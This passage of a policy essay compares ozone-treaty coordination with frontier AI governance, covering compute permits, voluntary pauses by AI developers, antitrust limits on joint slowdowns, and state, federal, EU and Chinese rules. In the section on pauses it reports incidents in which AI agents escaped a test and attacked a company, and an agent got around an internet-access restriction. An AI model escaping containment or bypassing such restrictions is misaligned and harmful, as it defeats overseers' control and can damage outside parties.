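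These restrictions could change what was in a state's own interest, as Barrett (2003) argued in *Environment and Statecraft*. In his earlier theory, a treaty among ten states shrank to two members when each state's restraint lost it 1.5 and gave every state, itself included, 1. Suppose members now refuse to trade with non-members, and both sides lose 0.2 from each broken trading relationship. A state that leaves a treaty of ten saves the 1.5, but loses the 1 from its own restraint and another 1.8 in trade with nine members. It ends up 1.3 worse off, so it stays. The remaining members can easily carry out the threat, because each loses only 0.2 by cutting off one deserter. In the earlier theory, they could punish a deserter only by giving up their own restraint, and each would have lost 7.5.

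A trade ban helps only once enough states have joined. With the same numbers, a state prefers to stay out if five others are members, because joining would cut it off from the four that are not. Once six others have joined, it prefers to join too, and so do all the rest. Under a rule that suited this problem, the protocol would take effect only when at least 11 countries, representing two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

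Trade restrictions were not enough to bring in China and India. Both used few CFCs per person, expected to build many millions of refrigerators, and saw no reason to pay more for them because of damage richer countries had done. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' additional cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and the promise of another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

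The fund works like the bargain in the earlier two-state example, in which a worried state pays a more confident one to stop. Such a bargain was practical because there were few producers, whereas nobody could have bought out the owners of hundreds of millions of refrigerators. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants over about a decade, and inspectors could visit each plant.

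Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries now report almost no CFC production. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. It survives in the air for about fifty years, so scientists could predict how quickly its concentration should fall. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues showed that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking. The team calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody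 was probably making the gas again. The difference between measurements in the northern and southern hemispheres, combined with models of the winds, suggested a source in eastern Asia.

Two further investigations looked for the source in different ways. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers and published the results in *Blowing It* (2018). Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Rigby and colleagues examined readings from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 levels rose sharply when the wind came from certain directions, and the team used weather models to trace the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) attributed 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China,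 mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

China inspected factories and tightened its monitoring and enforcement. It reported finding far less illegal production than the air measurements implied, but emissions fell. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008 to 2012 average. A companion study by Park and colleagues traced a large part of the fall to eastern China.

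China had banned CFC-11 and had promised other countries to keep it banned, but the state failed to control small firms on its own territory. The treaty mattered because it gave other governments a standing forum in which to raise the evidence, and gave China a commitment to defend. But researchers at a foreign station could detect the cheating only because the gas crossed the border. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable, so other governments would have to negotiate for access to the data centres or some other source of information.

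### Tradable permits for training runs

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published on its website in February 2026, Joel Christoph proposes regulating frontier AI with something like the EU's emissions trading system. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and sell permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and the rating would set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needed. A run of 10^26 operations would need permits for half that amount with a multiplier of 0.5, and for twice that amount with a multiplier of 2. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

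The plan is attractive because cloud companies already meter compute by the hour for billing, and because a developer would save money by improving its safeguards. Christoph would also spend revenue from the permits on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, somewhat like the Multilateral Fund. He acknowledges that compute use is not the same as harm, that developers might split their runs to stay below a threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring.

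Trading causes a more basic difficulty. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever plant emits it, so the EU doesn't need to care who ends up with the allowances. For AI, who holds the permits matters a great deal. If five developers each hold permits for one unit of compute and one buys the others' permits, it can train a model with five times as much compute as any of them could have used before, while the total stays under the cap. A market tends to deliver scarce permits to whoever expects to profit most, which may well be the developer closest to a dangerous capability. A limit on the size of each training run would prevent this, but most of the protection would then come from that limit rather than from the cap and trading.

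The cap would also loosen as developers learned to train models more efficiently. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady, and guess by how much. A cap on carbon dioxide emissions doesn't have this problem, because research doesn't change how much a tonne of the gas warms the planet.

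Having few firms makes a permit system easier to police but worse as a market. The EU's system covers thousands of plants whose costs of cutting emissions vary widely, so trading saves a lot of money. With only five AI developers buying permits, trading would save less, and a rich developer could buy permits to keep them from its rivals.

American regulation of CFCs offers a closer precedent than the EU's carbon market. After the Montreal Protocol, the Environmental Protection Agency gave tradable allowances to the few American producers and to importers. It weighted the allowances by risk, so a kilogram of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 kilograms of CFC-11. Chemists could measure how much ozone each compound destroyed, but evaluators have no such measure for a developer's safeguards. Christoph's multiplier would therefore bring back the subjective judgement that counting compute was supposed to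 avoid. And the allowances only divided up an American limit that the protocol had already fixed.

Christoph's proposal has no equivalent of that limit. If the United States alone capped compute, developers could rent it abroad, and Chinese developers would not need permits. If a group of countries shared one cap, they would first have to agree on its size and how to divide it, the kind of bargain climate negotiators have found hardest. Even within one country, passing such a law could be difficult. An essay in Resources, an energy and environmental policy magazine, lists carbon prices among the useful policies the United States still lacks at the federal level.

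### What the small number of producers changed

Few companies made CFCs, so the ozone negotiators could know what each one produced and roughly what it would cost to stop. Several of these companies could also sell the replacements, so a ban threatened one product rather than the whole business. Once DuPont preferred a treaty to being regulated alone, the largest American producer no longer opposed American diplomats at home. Frontier AI developers are also few, and some may also come to prefer a common rule to a national one. But none of them has a safer substitute ready to sell to the same customers, and no government in 1987 thought that giving up CFCs would leave it weaker than a military rival.

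Even with these advantages, the United States could not protect its own citizens from CFCs made abroad. It could ban CFC spray cans at home, but it needed a treaty to restrain ICI, a trade ban to discourage countries from staying out, and money to persuade China and India to join. The small number of producers made the Montreal Protocol easier to negotiate, pay for and check, but countries still had to agree to it.

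## What AI firms have agreed and done by themselves

There are so few frontier developers that a deal among their chief executives might be enough to slow AI down without any law or treaty. In *An easy coordination problem?*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2026) asked what would stop them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all called AI a huge risk to humanity while racing to build it. Grace thought that if the four decided together to pause, they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on each other, because they are rich, clever and powerful. She did not think they were trying very hard.

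Behind the post's questions is a serious argument that a race nobody wants can continue simply because nobody is sure the others would stop. In the earlier two-state example with a loss of 200, each side did best by copying the other, so neither had a reason to cheat. Some developers claim to be in that position. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an Anthropic essay which said that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. If the other three companies feel the same way, they need a meeting and a way to see what the others are training, rather than a government to punish cheats.

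However, investors have paid for growth, and if one of the four chief executives gave up a lead, they could look for a replacement who would race. Even OpenAI's board did not have the final say over who ran the company. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but pressure from investors and nearly all the staff brought him back within five days. Hassabis has even less freedom because Google DeepMind is only part of Alphabet.

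Grace also concedes that China's leader is one of the necessary people, and asks whether the problem is that none of the four has his phone number. A bigger problem is that they may be unable to offer him what he wants. China might want the United States to lift its restrictions on advanced chips, which no company can do, and Amodei supports those restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Coordination within the United States is therefore easier, and the companies have had several chances to achieve it.

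### Promises from Seoul to Washington

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for exceeding them, as with national targets under the Paris Agreement. METR counted 12 companies that had published a safety policy of this kind by March 2025, none of them Chinese.

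Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be open about what the models can do. The commitments do not include the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept within set limits.

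Anthropic had made a version of that promise before anyone else. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, which is a sensible reason for the change. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the promise no longer applies. Anthropic could also change its policy by itself, which it could not have done with a law.

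Five months later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone, and that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Some signatories had the power and contacts that Grace had in mind, but they did not think they could manage a slowdown privately.

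### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, so that AI could advance faster than anyone can understand it. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He believed a slowdown of a year or two would give researchers time to study and correct such faults.

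His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic took only the first step alone. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third was up to governments. The first step, the only one he thought a company could take alone, makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow anyone down. He wanted companies to start on common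 standards without waiting for a law. But in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that will not cooperate.

Altman replied the same day in a post reproduced in Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. He called the commitment to outside evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would match it. Musk also agreed with Amodei but promised less. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg was not one of Grace's four, but Meta has one of the largest stocks of computing power, and a pact without it would leave a rich competitor free to catch up.

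Altman's quick reply fits Amodei's theory of how good practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says that when Anthropic hires people who liked one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into both the race to adopt safety practices and the race to develop AI faster. The mechanism also seems better suited to practices that require small sacrifices. A developer that gives evaluators access has to give up some secrecy and provide some desks, while one that slows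 its progress could lose its customers.

Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the end of November. The American Conservative reported that one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, would receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years. An evaluator paid about $200 million a year by the company it evaluates has an obvious reason not to upset it. A government could remove that conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators and charging the companies for them.

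On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Meta's signature suggests that companies will promise auditing much more readily than they will make promises about speed. Two months later there was still no real enforcement and no new law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

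By then the companies were asking for rules more openly. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Amodei asked Congress to legislate, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Less than three months earlier, he had asked companies to set interim standards together.

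### The pauses so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily held back work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI decided for itself when its controls were good enough to start again. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

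Another incident led to a wider pause that month. An agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

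Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. In November it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. No incident prompted the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not far enough along. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and it barred each new model from helping to develop its successors for the first 14 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make all AI companies wait 60 to 90 days.

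These pauses are evidence that a developer can slow down without a law, at least briefly. They do not seem to have ruined either company. Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. But one day's trading is a poor guide to what investors would accept, and Anthropic had released two new models earlier that month.

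Most of the pauses also followed a failure of the company's own systems. When agents break out of a test, the developer faces lawsuits, angry governments and doubts about whether it can control its product, so it has selfish reasons to stop. Those reasons are weaker when the danger is mainly to other people. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit-seeking firms also do too little in that case.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The lead over models that anyone can download may be shorter, at just over four months according to a Mozilla estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. American rivals are closer still, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between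 mid-October and 18 November. A company can occasionally pause like this on its own, but a pause of the year or two that Amodei hoped for would require the others to slow down as well.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

In the United States, an agreement among AI firms to slow down development could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means a court condemns them without considering the reasons. If five carmakers agreed to build fewer cars, they could not defend themselves by proving that this had made the roads safer. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop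 developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it the same way.

Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on its members competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous for an industry. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who bought nothing from them.

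The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause similar models until the danger was under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who then triggers the pauses, and greatest if the companies sign a pact with one another. The features that would make companies keep to a pause, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

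This may weaken the advantage that firms have over states in Barrett's theory, which is that they can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it. If AI firms signed a contract to pause, a court might instead use it as evidence against them. Each firm can still legally pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but a pause by a single firm is the least likely to last.

AI firms can still cooperate without agreeing to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down jointly with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second much more favorably. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial protection for pacing. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI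 Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of lawsuits may discourage even useful joint testing and information sharing.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow down the improvement of their products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a waiver from competition law. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision not to wait as evidence of intent. They want an end to the alleged agreement and damages of three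 times their losses.

The suit does not prove that the companies agreed to anything, since each could have had its own reasons for publicly supporting a slowdown. But years of litigation are expensive even for a company that wins. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that in late October the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could separate itself from the case and go to arbitration.

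Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Congress had not granted the exemption by the end of November.

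It is reasonable to suspect that commercial interest influenced Amodei's call for pacing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when he made it. A leader has more to gain than its challengers from an agreement that keeps every firm in its current position, and a company can be sincere about the danger and still prefer the remedy that protects its market share. An exemption for such an agreement would therefore need conditions, such as the presence of a government official and an expiry date.

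Congress could also order the pause itself. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Either way, Congress can remove the obstacle of American competition law, but an American waiver would not bind a Chinese developer or protect the companies from European competition law.

### What happened to the banks' climate alliance

Banks had already tried something similar for the climate. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with 43 members and the backing of the UN Environment Programme, and grew to more than 140 members holding about 40% of the world's banking assets. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets.

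The alliance faced the same legal attack as the AI companies. In 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership, and Republicans in Congress later accused investors and climate groups of running a "climate cartel". No court ruled that the alliance was illegal. But after Trump won the election in November 2024, all six banks left within about five weeks of each other. Canadian, Japanese and British banks followed. The remaining members weakened the rules in April 2025 and voted to close the alliance that October.

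It may not have achieved much while it lasted. *Business as Usual*, a 2024 study by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez of lending in Europe, found that banks with climate commitments changed their lending no differently from banks without them. A bank that turned away an oil company would have lost the fees, and the oil company could have borrowed elsewhere.

Five AI developers are easier to keep together than 140 banks, and an AI disaster could hurt the developers directly, whereas warming does little immediate damage to a bank. But the banks' alliance began to collapse because six members decided that belonging was politically dangerous, not because it had too many members. American AI companies depend on the US government's goodwill at least as much as those six banks do.

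### Seats for companies at the negotiating table

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, would give companies a formal role instead of leaving them to make private deals. In *The AI Power Paradox*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2023, they argued that AI companies already have something like a state's power over their technology, because they control it and understand it best. They concluded that governments cannot govern AI alone and should include companies when they make the rules. They proposed bodies including a Geotechnology Stability Board, modeled on the Financial Stability Board, to respond to AI crises.

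The proposal addresses a weakness of governments, which often learn about a dangerous capability only when its developer tells them. But the Financial Stability Board is an awkward model for it, because the board's members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies. The big banks supply information and comment on drafts, but they are not members.

Companies also lack public authority. A developer cannot fine a rival or search its data centre, and citizens who dislike its decisions cannot vote it out. Its directors have duties to shareholders, who may live anywhere. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei himself warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Suleyman, who ran an AI start-up and now runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios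 that there was "no path forward without regulation".

Giving companies a seat need not give them control, however. At the International Labour Organization, employers and trade unions have voted on treaties alongside governments since 1919. Each country sends four delegates, of whom two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. AI companies could vote on similar terms, with votes for their users or employees to balance theirs. But a labour treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and those states must then apply it to their own employers.

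## What national law can require of frontier developers

A legislature can bind companies whether or not they asked for common rules. By December 2026, California, the European Union and China had rules in force for frontier developers or for the models they release. New York and Illinois had approved laws similar to California's, but the US Congress had not passed one.

### Three American states

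The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A cutoff like this, based on the amount of computation used in training, is called a compute threshold. A covered developer must publish a report on the model's uses and limits by the time it releases the model. It must also tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model, within 15 days.

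Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

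California largely lets each company decide what to put in its framework. If a company includes a voluntary promise like those made in Seoul, a court can enforce it for as long as it stays in the framework. Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026, also requires developers to have outsiders check their work, which the other two do not.

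Drafts of both earlier laws included such checks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how the drafts changed. California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's removed theirs after fierce opposition. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were those closest to what companies already did.

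### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would be the first federal law of this kind. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds duties as developers get bigger. All of them would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new official in the Commerce Department. "Large" developers would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the framework. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

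A company can pass this kind of audit by faithfully following a bad plan. For "very large" developers, the bill therefore adds a second outside reviewer, an independent verification organisation, to judge whether the plan itself is good enough. The government would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. But the developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, which is the same conflict of interest that Anthropic has with Accenture, although here a regulator would oversee the verifier.

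Under the bill, these organisations would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is looser than it sounds. A model that would bring benefits worth $200 billion would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is $100 billion. A government that wanted to keep the chance of disaster below a fixed level would need a different test.

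If a verification organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then suspend the model's release, its use inside the company or its development. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the risk was imminent. The company could challenge an order in court, and would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for ignoring one.

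The bill would also grow weaker over time, because officials could raise its compute threshold but not lower it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continues, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using an eighth of the computation, and the law would not cover the new model.

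### Which rules would survive in the states

Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. This is federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Trahan's office says the provision targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

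On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the new version would change the clause so that a state law survives if it protects people better than the federal one. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would then replace California's 15-day deadline, but Illinois could still require a stricter audit than the federal one. Trahan had not yet released the full text.

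Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement. They cite a report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

His absence matters because the bill needs Republican votes in the new Congress. The November elections gave the Democrats at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, or every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In the original bill, Republicans accepted federal duties in exchange for Democrats giving up state ones, and the floor takes away most of what the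 Republicans got.

Trump might well veto a law that imposed requirements on frontier developers. His executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government early access to their models, and Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that it expressly rejected compulsory licensing. The White House accord that he and six companies signed in September is also voluntary. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The firm expects a push for legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

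*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the state laws stay in force, and they work to some extent as national laws because a developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for California and another for Texas.

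### How many firms the thresholds catch

A training run of 10^26 operations is no longer very large. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a real training run, so the run needs nearly 3 million chip-days. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents in Memphis, could finish it in about ten days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $140 million, which many companies and a good number of governments could afford.

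The list is therefore short mainly because of the tests for revenue and spending. An earlier draft of the federal bill used California's revenue threshold of $500 million, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed the companies that draft would cover as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The other counts in this table are rough estimates based on what developers are known to spend and own.

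| Rule | Test | Firms it probably catches |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, full duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The five that Hendrix names, perhaps a few more |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Over 10^26 operations | Perhaps ten |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Slightly fewer than ten |
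| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Five to seven |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations | A dozen or more |

The middle rows are uncertain mostly because Microsoft, Amazon and the big Chinese companies do not always publish how much computation their models took. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer in "interstate or foreign commerce", so on paper it could include Alibaba, but it would be much harder to collect a fine from the company for something it did in Hangzhou.

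A start-up that spends $3 billion on research and sells nothing would fall outside the "large" tier, because a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Capable models can also be well below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model and the amount of text it used in training, from which the usual formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. This is a thirtieth of the American threshold and less than a third of the European one, yet V3 came close to the best American models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024.

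### China's check before release

China's main rules apply when a company offers a model to the public. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. American state laws, by contrast, let a developer release a model as soon as it has published the required documents.

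The assessment is mostly about what a model will say, so a model that is good at breaking into computers can still pass. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers 31 risks, from subversion and ethnic hatred to false advertising and breach of privacy, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company also tests whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse.

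Newer Chinese documents address the dangers that worry American legislators. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards body published in September 2025, lists loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and supervising AI safety, but leaves the details to later rules. The 2023 measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer needs no permission to train a model.

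The Chinese state can do more than its formal law provides for. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint a director. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to cancel their orders for one of Nvidia's chips, without publishing a rule. The government could probably slow its AI developers through informal instructions alone. For now it mostly encourages them, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through the economy.

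### How Brussels reaches companies in California

The EU has hardly any frontier developers, so it regulates access to its 450 million consumers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, summarise their training data and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

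Under European rules, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can designate smaller models as carrying systemic risk too. According to CSIS, the European rules cover more models than any current American state law and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

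Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. The act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies.

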